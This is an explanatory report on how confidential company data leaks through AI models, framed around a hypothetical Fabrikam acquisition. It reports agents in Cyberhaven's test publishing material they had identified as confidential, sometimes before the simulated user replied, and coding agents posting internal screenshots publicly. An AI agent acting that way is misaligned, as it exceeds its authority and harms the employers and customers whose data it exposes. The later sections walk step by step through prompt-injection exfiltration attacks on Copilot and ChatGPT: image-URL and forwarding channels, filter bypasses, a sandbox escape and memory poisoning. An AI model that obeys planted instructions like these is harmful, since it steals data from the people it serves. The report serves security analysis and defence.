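CISA's security sensors quickly flagged the uploads in August, and one official told Politico of several warnings in the first week of that month alone. The warnings evidently came too late to keep the files inside the agency, since officials then had to assess the damage. Community Bank has not said when its employee sent the data, so it may have found the upload within hours or after a year. In New South Wales, almost seven months passed before the public heard, but the authority may have spent some of that time working out whose data was in the spreadsheet. The dates alone don't show how much of a delay came from detection and how much from investigation.

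Community Bank's customers and shareholders could read about the incident six days after its discovery, probably because of the SEC rule. But the CISA uploads did not reach the news until officials talked to a reporter, more than five months after the first warnings.

The published evidence does not suggest that the person in any of these cases meant to steal or sell anything. The usual explanation is that employees want to get ordinary work done faster. This is plausible, since a long spreadsheet of applicants' cases is the kind of file people ask an assistant to sort or summarise, but it is an inference. Community Bank did not explain in its filing what its employee was trying to do, and the New South Wales authority did not give a purpose in its account. It is also not known how well the tools performed. The repeated warnings at CISA could mean that Gottumukkala found ChatGPT useful enough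 to return to, or only that he uploaded several files in one sitting.

An employer may sometimes be able to limit the damage after an upload, despite the common claim that it cannot get the data back. Community Bank says it reached the vendor in time to prevent training on its data. An employer that acts quickly can also ask the employee to delete the chat and the file, but the person may no longer work there. In New South Wales, the authority described the uploader as a former employee by the time it made the incident public. The employer can also ask the provider to delete the data, and Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the contracting documents. If the provider agrees, the employer usually has to take its word that the copies are gone. Deletion also does nothing about anyone who has already read them.

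These few cases are probably a poor sample of what employees upload. Harmonic Security found more legal text than any other kind of sensitive data except code, yet most of the detailed public cases involve personal records. Disclosure laws probably explain the difference. State breach laws in the US, and the New South Wales privacy law under which the authority reported its upload, protect people whose personal information gets out. If the Fabrikam analyst had pasted the bid price and draft contract into a personal account, those laws would not have required the company to tell anyone. A listed buyer might owe the seller notice under a confidentiality agreement, and it would have to consider whether the upload was material to its investors. If it decided the upload was not, the public would probably never hear of it.

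## How does an approved assistant show data to the wrong people without any attack?

In BlackFog's survey, 77% of the AI exposures that security leaders reported involved a company-approved tool. An approved assistant connected to the company's files can disclose confidential data even when every employee follows the rules, because it can open whatever the person asking can open, which is often more than that person needs or knows about.

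### How an open file becomes an answer

Suppose that in 2022 a payroll officer at the company that wants to buy Fabrikam put a spreadsheet of 4,000 employees' job titles, salaries and bonuses on a shared site so that two colleagues could check it. To avoid access requests, the officer set the site to be open to everyone in the company. The colleagues finished within a week, and the officer forgot about the file. For four years nobody else opened it, because finding it required knowing about the site or thinking of a search term that matched "PR_check_v3".

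A company connects an assistant to its files, including a salary spreadsheet that every employee has permission to open. An engineer with a pay review coming up asks the assistant what senior engineers earn. The search skips files the engineer isn't allowed to open, but it includes the spreadsheet. The rows on senior engineers closely match the question, so the model replies with a salary range and perhaps some names.

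The permission check worked correctly. The payroll officer exposed the salaries in 2022, and they leaked when the engineer asked the assistant a question. This could happen even if the engineer wasn't looking for colleagues' pay, because asking for help preparing for the review could bring up the same rows.

Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 news report that Microsoft Copilot customers had found the assistant could let staff read HR documents and chief executives' emails. It is hard to tell how common such cases are, because companies seldom have to announce them when, for example, one employee learns another's salary.

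The company can correct the site's permissions or hide the site from the assistant. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), every customer with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences can hide a chosen site from Copilot with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. Hiding the site stops the engineer from getting the answer through Copilot, but anyone with the link can still open the spreadsheet.

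### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft also lets administrators write a DLP policy that keeps Copilot from processing any email, Office document or PDF with a particular sensitivity label, wherever it is stored. In early 2026 this type of policy failed for two mail folders.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued service advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. The company attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault affected the chat's "work" tab, which can search a user's mail and files. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by its next update on 24 February.

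Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the fault began. Office 365 IT Pros asked whether it had always existed or came in with a later change. Reporters who described a month-long failure counted from the first complaint, which shows only when a customer noticed the fault.

According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft's advisory went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. Microsoft had described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which gave administrators little reason to think that a security control had failed. A writer for Office 365 IT Pros, who covers Microsoft 365 for a living, learned of the fault from a reader's comment, even though it affected the writer's own organisation.

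Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a weak source. The statement is probably accurate about who read what, because Copilot searches with the signed-in user's rights and the two folders hold that user's own sent and unsent messages. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably had access to whole threads, including other people's messages, but the user had received those too.

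But customers had written the policy to keep certain emails away from the software, whoever was asking, and Microsoft did not address that in its reply. A law firm, for example, may have promised a client that no AI system would process the client's papers, and the fault could have broken that promise even if no unauthorised person read them. A summary can also reach more people than the original email, for example when the user pastes it into shared meeting notes.

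Labels leave gaps even when the policy works. The rule that Office 365 IT Pros describes covers emails, Office files and PDFs, so it would not cover a plain-text export from the payroll system. It would cover the salary spreadsheet only if somebody had labelled it, and an officer careless enough to give 4,000 people access may not have added a label.

The block can also reveal that confidential content exists. After the fix, the author sent an email labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The author already knew about the email, but if Copilot responds the same way to labelled documents on an open site, an employee who asked about Fabrikam would learn that the company had something confidential on file about it.

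### When the answer reaches more than one person

Ordinary permission checks cover only what the person asking is allowed to see. Suppose Fabrikam's finance director emails the analyst to ask when an offer might arrive, and the analyst asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches the analyst's mail and finds a board note that the finance director isn't allowed to read. The note gives the highest price the buyer will pay and the date the financing should be ready. The assistant drafts a reply saying that an offer should follow once the bank confirms funding up to that price. A careful analyst would delete the figure, but an assistant that sends replies by itself would disclose it.

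Something similar can happen when several people write a document together. If one author asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, it may draw on files that only that author can open, and every other reader then sees the result. Bhatt and colleagues focus mainly on outsiders who exploit this weakness on purpose, but an ordinary request can cause the same disclosure.

Under one proposed rule, an assistant may use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction has the right to open it. If the analyst can open 20,000 files and a colleague on the deal can open 6,000 of them, a message between the two could draw only on those 6,000. Copying in Fabrikam's finance director, who can open only 12 files, all in a shared folder, would cut the number to 12 at most. If the analyst reviews the draft, the assistant may ask for explicit consent to use other files, but if it sends messages without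 review, it must leave them out.

Everyone who uses a fine-tuned model must be able to open every document it was trained on, so the company has to match a group of people with a set of documents before training. Finding the largest such match is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct permission list, they take the people on it, collect all the documents that the whole group can open, and add anyone else who can open all of them. Then they pick the match with the most person-document pairs. Copilot Tuning builds on this shortcut.

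The method can favour an overly general model. If all 4,000 employees can open 1,000 documents, that match has 4 million links, while a deal team of ten people who can open 30,000 documents has only 300,000. The method would therefore choose the model for all employees, which would contain no information about Fabrikam. An administrator can avoid this by naming the deal team as the group, and the system then collects every document that all ten members may open.

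The rule for shared answers enforces permissions correctly, but it would block a lot of useful work. A supplier who tells a customer when an order will arrive often takes the date from an internal schedule that the customer cannot open. Bhatt and colleagues would let the employee consent to each such use, but people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The rule also relies on correct permissions. All 4,000 employees can open the salary spreadsheet, so the rule would allow its contents in any message between them. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permission lists change and can contain errors, which companies must detect and correct.

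### Can the model itself hold back?

Where permissions allow a disclosure, the remaining safeguard is the model's judgement. Cyberhaven tested this judgement in agents, which are assistants that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the researchers simulated a company's marketing work and told the agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal documents, including board papers and customer data identified as confidential.

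The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, disclosed information in 57 of 60 runs and published entire confidential files in 16 of them. The other two models disclosed information in 30 of 40 runs. Business Quarter did not name any of the five. The agents often identified the material as confidential during the task and published it anyway.

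Asking the user for approval gave little protection. The researchers programmed a simulated user to tell the agents to use their own judgement. In 69 of the 87 runs, the information became public without the agent raising it with the user, and in 54 cases the agent published before the user had replied. An approval step would therefore work better if separate software held back the publication and showed the user exactly what would be published.

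The main count seems reliable. People checked 29 runs and confirmed a disclosure in every one, though they disagreed with the automated classification in three. But the test covered only one simulated company and one task, and the agents had both the secrets and a way to publish them. If the performance figures appeared only in the board papers, an agent could hardly finish the report without disclosing something. Cyberhaven sells data security software and did not include its own product for agents in the test. The 87% shows that marking a document as confidential is a weak safeguard when the model is free to publish, but it doesn't estimate how often companies' agents leak.

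Agents have also published real companies' internal data. Markovic reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) that researchers at the security firm Glow had found more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations in public folders on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The screenshots showed customer billing records and an internal payments console, among other things.

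Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, traces the leak to a missing feature in GitHub's command-line tool, which could not attach pictures to a proposed change. Developers had asked their coding agents to show how a page looked before and after a change, so the agents created new public folders, put the screenshots there and linked to them. In 93% of cases the folder was under an employee's personal username, where a company checking its own GitHub account would not look. Glow counted the images that strangers could reach, but not how many strangers opened them.

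### What the benchmarks measure

Academic tests allow a comparison between models. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents refuse direct requests for confidential data. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, built a simulated company in Salesforce's software for managing customer records and sent the agents 240 requests for other customers' details, internal performance figures and confidential company rules.

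With standard instructions, the nine models refused 0% to 2.1% of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at ordinary customer-facing tasks, refused only one request. When the researchers added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information, refusal rates ranged from 1.7% to 62.9%. Several models then did worse at their ordinary work, but others did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 33.1% of customer-facing tasks, down from 38.8%. The models are now old, and the near-zero refusal rates partly reflect the standard instructions, since an agent has little basis for refusing if nobody has told it who may see what.

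The problem is harder when a request is legitimate but the answer should leave something out. Three 2026 benchmarks test this using contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting where the information was first shared, so a fact may be fine to send to one person and wrong to send to another.

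*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to message a colleague or outsider. Each task normally had four pieces of information that the message needed and four that the recipient should not get. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) used 117 scenarios in personal apps such as calendars and to-do lists. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built 936 tasks across tools that companies also use, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The table shows some of their results.

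| Test | Agent | Completed the task | Disclosed protected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 93.0% (share of needed items sent) | 27.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.1% (share of needed items sent) | 15.8% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| Goel and Gurevych | GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% |
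| Guo and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% |

A company that chose its assistant by how well it completes tasks could end up with one of those that leak the most. A low disclosure rate can also come from withholding needed information or refusing requests. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed little partly because it left out almost half of what the recipient needed, and GPT-5.4 refused or deflected 41.9% of the requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7%, so its low rate reflects better choices about what to share.

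The leak rate also depends on the software that runs the model. Claude Opus 5 disclosed protected information in 32.5% of tasks when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, and in 43.6% when run in OpenClaw. Repetition raises the risk further, which matters to a company that has an agent send the same kind of report every week. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of them.

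The researchers looked for difficult cases, so the rates do not predict what happens in an ordinary office. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. Goel and Gurevych used a search that favoured scenarios with inappropriate disclosures, and they advise treating their figures as a ranking of agents. Fu and colleagues did not select for leaks in this way, which may partly explain their lower rates. However, they judged only the final message, and Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) warns that an agent can mishandle sensitive data before giving an acceptable final answer.

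Agents leak some kinds of data much more often than others. In tests by Guo and colleagues, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers on average, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Much of what companies want to protect looks more like the second group. A maximum bid price, for example, is just a number in a sentence. Fu and colleagues cite disclosing a walk-away price during a negotiation as an example of what models fail to judge.

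The wording of a request also affects how much an assistant discloses. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5 disclosed more when the user stressed the importance of the task and asked for thoroughness. The rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources to consult without first checking them for sensitive material. Both are ordinary ways to ask for a good report. Agents also leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models sent more of what the recipient needed but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to smaller models overlooking sensitive details in long documents.

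Better instructions reduce disclosure, but test results differ on whether they also make agents worse at their tasks. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of instructions on three models, including one that made the agent name the recipient and the norms for that person before writing. The average disclosure rate, excluding refusals, fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents completed more tasks. Fu and colleagues found a smaller drop for GPT-5, from 27.8% to about 21% or 22%, and the share of needed information it sent also fell, from 93.0% to between 81.0% and 84.9%. Much of the difference may be because GPT-5 already sent most of the needed information, while Goel and Gurevych's models often left out required items before the new instructions.

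Goel and Gurevych also tested a separate model that removed sensitive items from each draft before it was sent. It cut disclosures from 37.7% to 10.2% of all runs, but task completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about the message's purpose and deleted things the recipient needed. A filter with access to the recipient's permissions might do better in a company, provided the permissions were right.

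## How can an outsider make an assistant send data out?

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to steal data. An outsider who wants a company's data has no login, so the usual method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email or web page that the assistant will read. If the assistant follows them, it does so with the employee's access to files and mail.

Between 2025 and December 2026, security researchers demonstrated this kind of theft several times against Microsoft's Copilot products and ChatGPT. Researchers found every flaw described below, and the providers then fixed them. Nobody has publicly identified a customer that lost data through one.

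### Three conditions that have to meet

This kind of theft works only if the assistant can access private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and has some way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a rival bidder wants to know what the analyst's company will offer for Fabrikam. The rival emails the analyst what looks like a market update, containing text that asks for the price. The analyst's assistant can search the deal folder, read incoming mail and display pictures from the web. If the company disconnects the deal folder, the assistant may still follow the planted text, but it has no price to find. If the company keeps outside mail away from the assistant, the planted text never reaches the model. If the company closes every outbound channel, the assistant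 may still look up the price and include it in an answer, but only the analyst will see it.

Removing any one condition therefore stops the leak, but it doesn't prevent every kind of harm. Planted text could still make the assistant give the analyst a false summary of the market, which requires neither private data nor a way to send data out.

The three conditions are hard to separate because connecting a mailbox supplies two of them, confidential messages and messages from strangers. The outbound channel is also easy to overlook, because it can be as ordinary as loading a picture. When a browser requests a picture, it sends the full web address to the server, including any words added to that address. If an assistant writes the bid price into a picture's address, whoever owns the server can read the price in the server's records, even if the picture doesn't exist.

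### EchoLeak, from the email's arrival to the data's departure

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security start-up Aim Security, built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed only an email. They reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Aim and Microsoft made it public on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click on or open anything. That was its main novelty, because Willison had already seen similar thefts in a dozen other products, where the data left when somebody clicked a link.

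*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from what Aim Labs published. The attacker's email arrives in an employee's inbox. It contains ordinary text and no attachment, so a spam filter or malware scanner has little to detect. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for the passages closest to the question, and if the email is among them, it goes into the prompt alongside internal documents. The attacker can't choose when this happens, and the attack fails if Copilot never retrieves the email.

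Once the email is in the prompt, the model follows the planted text. It picks out sensitive details from the prompt and writes them into the address of a picture in its answer. Outlook or Teams displays the answer and requests the picture automatically. The browser accepts pictures only from approved domains. The attacker's server isn't one of them, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses is. The browser contacts the Teams service, which contacts the attacker's server, and the details appear in the attacker's records. The employee might notice only a picture that failed to load.

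Microsoft had built safeguards for several of these steps. One screened incoming text for planted instructions, another removed outside links from answers, and the list of approved domains limited where pictures could come from. The attack got past all of them. The list worked as designed and allowed a request to a trusted Microsoft address, but its designers also had to consider whether the service at that address would forward the request elsewhere.

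In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider with no account could take only data that one employee could read and that had reached the model's prompt. That could be very serious if the employee were the finance director and much less so for a trainee. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack achieved "full privilege escalation", which sounds more like control of the company's systems. Their title also calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. Thousands of companies used the product, but the attack itself remained a demonstration.

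### Later flaws in Copilot

The data security firm Varonis disclosed the next Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, in June 2026. Taler (2026), who found it, explains in *SearchLeak* that the planted text arrived in a link instead of an email. The link led to Microsoft's own Copilot search page and contained a request. When the employee clicked, Copilot carried out the request as though the employee had typed it. A filter that checks whether links lead to reputable sites would have let the link through because its address was on microsoft.com.

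The rest of the attack was much like EchoLeak. Copilot searched with the employee's permissions and put the data in the address of an image, and a Microsoft service on the approved list, this time Bing, forwarded it. Taler argues that the attack needed every weakness it exploited, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it.

Taler lists earnings reports, salaries and acquisition plans among the things the attacker could have reached. That follows from the employee's permissions, but the published demonstration took only the subject line of an email. However, some services put login codes in subject lines. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, such codes are often valid for several minutes, which may be long enough for an attacker to log in as the employee. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard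 severity scale, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. The score is lower because the employee has to click a link. Neither score estimates how likely an attack is.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a later attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Like SearchLeak, it needed one click on a link. It searched the apps a user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, and sent the data out through the feature that lets Copilot open a web page to summarise it, rather than through an image. Closing the browser tab straight after the click did not stop the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026.

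Varonis writes that CoSnitch takes data "from enterprises", but the software firm Hexnode points out that the research does not establish that the flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version companies buy. The flaw still matters to companies because, if an employee connects a work mailbox to a personal assistant, an attack on that assistant can reach the company's mail.

CoSnitch could also affect later conversations. Copilot Personal keeps a memory, a set of notes about the user that it carries from one chat to the next. Varonis showed that a web page could plant instructions there when the user asked Copilot to summarise the page. The instructions survived password changes and new sessions, so an employer's usual response to a compromised account, resetting the password and logging the user out everywhere, would not have removed them. Varonis calls them permanent, though the user could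 delete them in the memory settings, where few people probably look.

On 3 December 2026, the original EchoLeak team published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team by then worked for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, all three start with an unread email and an ordinary question that brings the email into the prompt. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each attack got the data out.

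One attack put the data in a picture's address and had Bing forward it. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed a click. Cato sent Microsoft its reports between 29 July and 20 August, so a route through Bing was still available weeks after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak.

Another method used documents that Copilot created. Copilot could save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file to the employee's cloud storage with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's automatic background processing of the file would then contact the linked address. In Cato's tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, without anyone opening the file, so an employee who noticed a strange answer and closed the chat would not have stopped it.

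The most direct attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft promised in its documentation no network traffic could enter or leave. The researchers got a program there to send data straight to an outside server. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reported in August that the security firm Rubrik had also escaped a Copilot sandbox that summer, using a single Word document, and reached Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

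Companies can also give the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's tools, but nobody has confirmed that those agents had the same flaw.

### When the request leaves from the provider's servers

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack that can take data out without passing it through the company's network. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that works through many sources and writes a report. The employee had connected Deep Research to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. An outsider sent the employee an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the employee asked for a summary of the day's mail, Deep Research read the instructions, added names, addresses and other details from the inbox to a web address, and opened it.

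In EchoLeak, the employee's software made the first request. The company could have recorded that request, although it would have looked like normal traffic to Microsoft. In ShadowLeak, the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and contacted the attacker from there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* draws the same contrast. The company's network carried only the employee's question and a normal-looking summary, so its records held no trace of the theft. A company list of forbidden or approved websites would not have helped, because the agent's requests never passed through the company's equipment.

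Radware says the attack worked about half the time in its simplest form and considerably more often after refinement. Disconnecting Gmail or turning off web access would have prevented the attack, so Radware overstates its case when it claims that the zero-click design makes the vulnerability "impossible to prevent". According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the flaw on 18 June and OpenAI patched it in early August. Radware was inviting customers to try a product for protecting agents when it published the research.

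Two of the ReLeak attacks also sent data out from the provider's side, through Microsoft's file processing and its sandbox. This is likely to become more common as assistants do more of their work in the cloud, and companies will depend more on the provider's records to learn what happened.

| Attack | Where the planted text was | What the employee did | How the data left | Reported and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
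| EchoLeak | Email | Asked a work question | Picture address, forwarded by Teams | January to May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Asked about the inbox | Web request from OpenAI's servers | 18 June to early August 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link | Clicked it | Picture address, forwarded by Bing | Fixed by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Link | Clicked it | Copilot's web page feature | December 2025 to 18 August 2026 |
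| ReLeak, pictures | Email | Asked a work question | Picture address, forwarded by Bing | Summer to 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Asked a work question | Link in a generated file | Summer to 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Asked a work question | Program in the sandbox | Summer to 17 September 2026 |

### How much the lack of known victims tells us

Microsoft said that no attacker had reached user data through EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. It also said it had no evidence that anyone had misused SearchLeak. Varonis saw no misuse of CoSnitch, and Cato knows of no customer that lost data through ReLeak. The summary above Faisal's article attributes the ReLeak statement to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it to Cato. Microsoft would be better placed to know, because it runs the servers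 that the stolen data would have passed through, while Cato can't see the records of every Copilot customer.

Microsoft's statements therefore deserve more weight. Once it knew how EchoLeak worked, it could search the Teams service's records for requests that fitted the pattern. How conclusive that search would be depends on how long Microsoft keeps those records and whether they include the full web address, which is where the stolen data would be.

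Customers' silence is much weaker evidence, because they had little to notice. The CoSnitch requests looked like Copilot opening any other page, and according to Varonis, the change to Copilot's memory left no log entry that security software would flag. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals had used one of these flaws against 20 companies and each company had a 5% chance of noticing. The chance that none of them noticed would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each company had a 50% chance, it would be about one in a million. So if detection is as poor as the researchers say, we would often hear nothing even after 20 successful thefts.

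Other facts suggest that thefts were rare or never happened. Each attack took specialists some effort to build, and a criminal who only wants access to a mailbox can often get it by tricking someone into giving up a password. Stolen customer records also tend to come to light when a thief tries to sell them or demands a ransom, but a rival bidder who had learned the Fabrikam price would have no reason to reveal it. The lack of known victims is therefore reasonably good evidence against large-scale theft but poor evidence against a few targeted thefts.

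The flaws stayed open for months after the providers knew about them. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch and about four to fix EchoLeak. It fixed the ReLeak picture route 12 to 16 weeks after Cato's report, depending on when in the reporting period Cato sent it. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it in that time. Finding flaws may also be getting easier. Antipov writes that Cato's researchers directed AI agents that created test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. Either Microsoft or criminals can use this method to find a flaw first.

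### Proposed remedies, and why the patches did not end the problem

The most obvious remedy is to separate outsiders' text from trusted text. Reddy and Gujral argue that a prompt should never put external emails directly beside the user's question and internal documents. They suggest spotlighting, which means tagging outside text and instructing the model not to follow commands inside it, but the model can still follow those commands.

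Programmers have solved a similar problem with databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, hoping the database will run it. Well-built websites now send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation between its instructions and its data, which are both ordinary language. Reddy and Gujral conclude that checking the format of the input can't reliably prevent prompt injection.

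A company could enforce the separation outside the model by never putting outside mail and internal files in the same prompt. That would have stopped EchoLeak and the ReLeak attacks, but it would also stop the analyst from asking whether the seller's draft contract matches the internal valuation. Companies buy connected assistants to answer that kind of question. The restriction would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the outsider's text arrived in the place reserved for the employee's request. To stop that attack, Copilot would also have to treat text in a link as an outsider's until the employee has read and approved it.

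Filtering incoming text for suspicious content is less disruptive. Microsoft already did this, and it has since begun removing certain links and images from outside content before the model reads it, according to Reddy and Gujral. But an instruction can be phrased in countless ways, and a filter strict enough to catch most of them would also block legitimate mail, which often contains requests from colleagues and suppliers. More than a year after EchoLeak, Microsoft's filter against planted instructions did not stop any of the three ReLeak attacks.

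Reddy and Gujral propose basing access controls on provenance, or where text came from. Ordinary software, rather than the model, would then control whether data can be sent out. In the Fabrikam case, the software would mark the seller's contract as outside material and the valuation as internal. An answer that drew on both would carry both marks, and a fixed rule could then prevent it from loading pictures, creating live links or sending messages without the analyst's approval. The analyst could still read the comparison. The rule would hold even if the model followed planted text, because the software would enforce it.

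A stricter option is the sharing rule of Bhatt and colleagues, which lets an assistant use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may open it. If the rival who sent the market update counted as involved, the assistant could use only documents the rival may open, which would exclude the bid price. Both options could tire employees with approval requests, because most people get some mail from outside the company.

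Restricting outbound requests seems to be the best tradeoff, since the assistant can still read everything it needs. Taler recommends reviewing every approved domain that will fetch an address supplied by a user, which would cover the Teams and Bing services. Taler also recommends cleaning an assistant's answer before the browser displays any of it. ReLeak shows that providers have to apply the same care to files the assistant creates and programs it runs.

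Customers can close few of these channels themselves, because most are inside the provider's product, but they can limit what an attack would reach. Varonis advises connecting fewer apps and, according to The Next Web, limiting the content that Copilot indexes. Radware recommends separate accounts for reading and acting, so that an assistant that reads the inbox has no permission to open web addresses. It also recommends logging every action and the reason for it. The log would not stop a theft, but the company could examine it afterwards.

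Microsoft and OpenAI made their fixes on their own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and each fix closed the particular route that researchers had shown. But the models still couldn't reliably tell an outsider's text from a legitimate instruction, and Copilot kept gaining features. The 2026 attacks used the sandbox and the generated files to send data out. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its results support it, because the same kind of email worked again.

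The product still had all three conditions after each patch. A lasting fix would have to remove one of them from every current and future feature. Customers would probably miss the outbound channel least. Pictures from outside addresses, live links in generated files and network access for the code interpreter are conveniences for most users, while customers buy the product so that it can read their mail and search their files. They would also need independent tests of any such restriction, because Cato's researchers got data out through the code interpreter after Microsoft had promised to block its network access.

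## How do stored conversations leak from the systems that hold them?

Someone who can open the database behind a chat assistant may be able to read everything that every employee has typed. By contrast, an outsider stealing data through the assistant itself has to plant text where the model will read it, and often has to wait for an employee to ask the right question.

A chat archive is an unusually rich target because people type things to an assistant that they seldom write in a document, since they want help thinking them through. The Fabrikam deal folder holds a finished valuation and a draft contract, but the analyst's chat history might also show the analyst asking whether the seller would take nine times earnings, or which clause the company could give up first. The history can also include passages that a connected assistant fetched from other files, so parts of a well-protected document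 may be stored in a less protected place.

Stored chats are usually kept in one place. A thief who gets into a mailbox gets one person's mail, while a chat database can hold the conversations of a whole company or, at a provider, of many companies. The service's software must be able to read old chats to show them to users, so encrypting the disks protects the chats if somebody steals a disk, but not if somebody gets the software to hand over the text. A simple bug can also expose chats, as in March 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

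Many companies log every interaction for training or quality checks. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* argues that this logging turns a familiar mistake, such as leaving a database open, into a much larger exposure.

### McKinsey's Lilli

In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey launched its own assistant, Lilli, which its consultants use to search the firm's research, analyse documents and draft work for clients. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a security start-up, broke into Lilli from the public internet. The agent had no login and started with only a domain name.

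CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent found a public manual listing all 200-plus endpoints on Lilli's servers. An endpoint is a web address that does one job, such as saving a search. Most of the endpoints required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those wrote users' searches to the database.

That endpoint was open to SQL injection, in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. Lilli's programmers had protected against the usual version. Suppose a request contains the pair "topic: pricing", where "topic" is the field name and "pricing" is the value. Lilli passed the value to the database safely but copied the field name straight into the command, so an attacker could put part of a command where "topic" should be. The agent discovered the flaw because the database's error messages repeated the field names. It made fifteen attempts, learning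 a little more about the command from each error, until the database returned live data.

Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. A popular free scanner missed it too. These misses are believable. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, points out that most testing tools try malicious values but leave the field names alone.

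CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day, and CodeWall published its account on 9 March. CodeWall said the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts, records of 728,000 files and 3.68 million chunks of the research documents that Lilli searched. McKinsey has about 40,000 staff, so some of the accounts probably belonged to people who had left.

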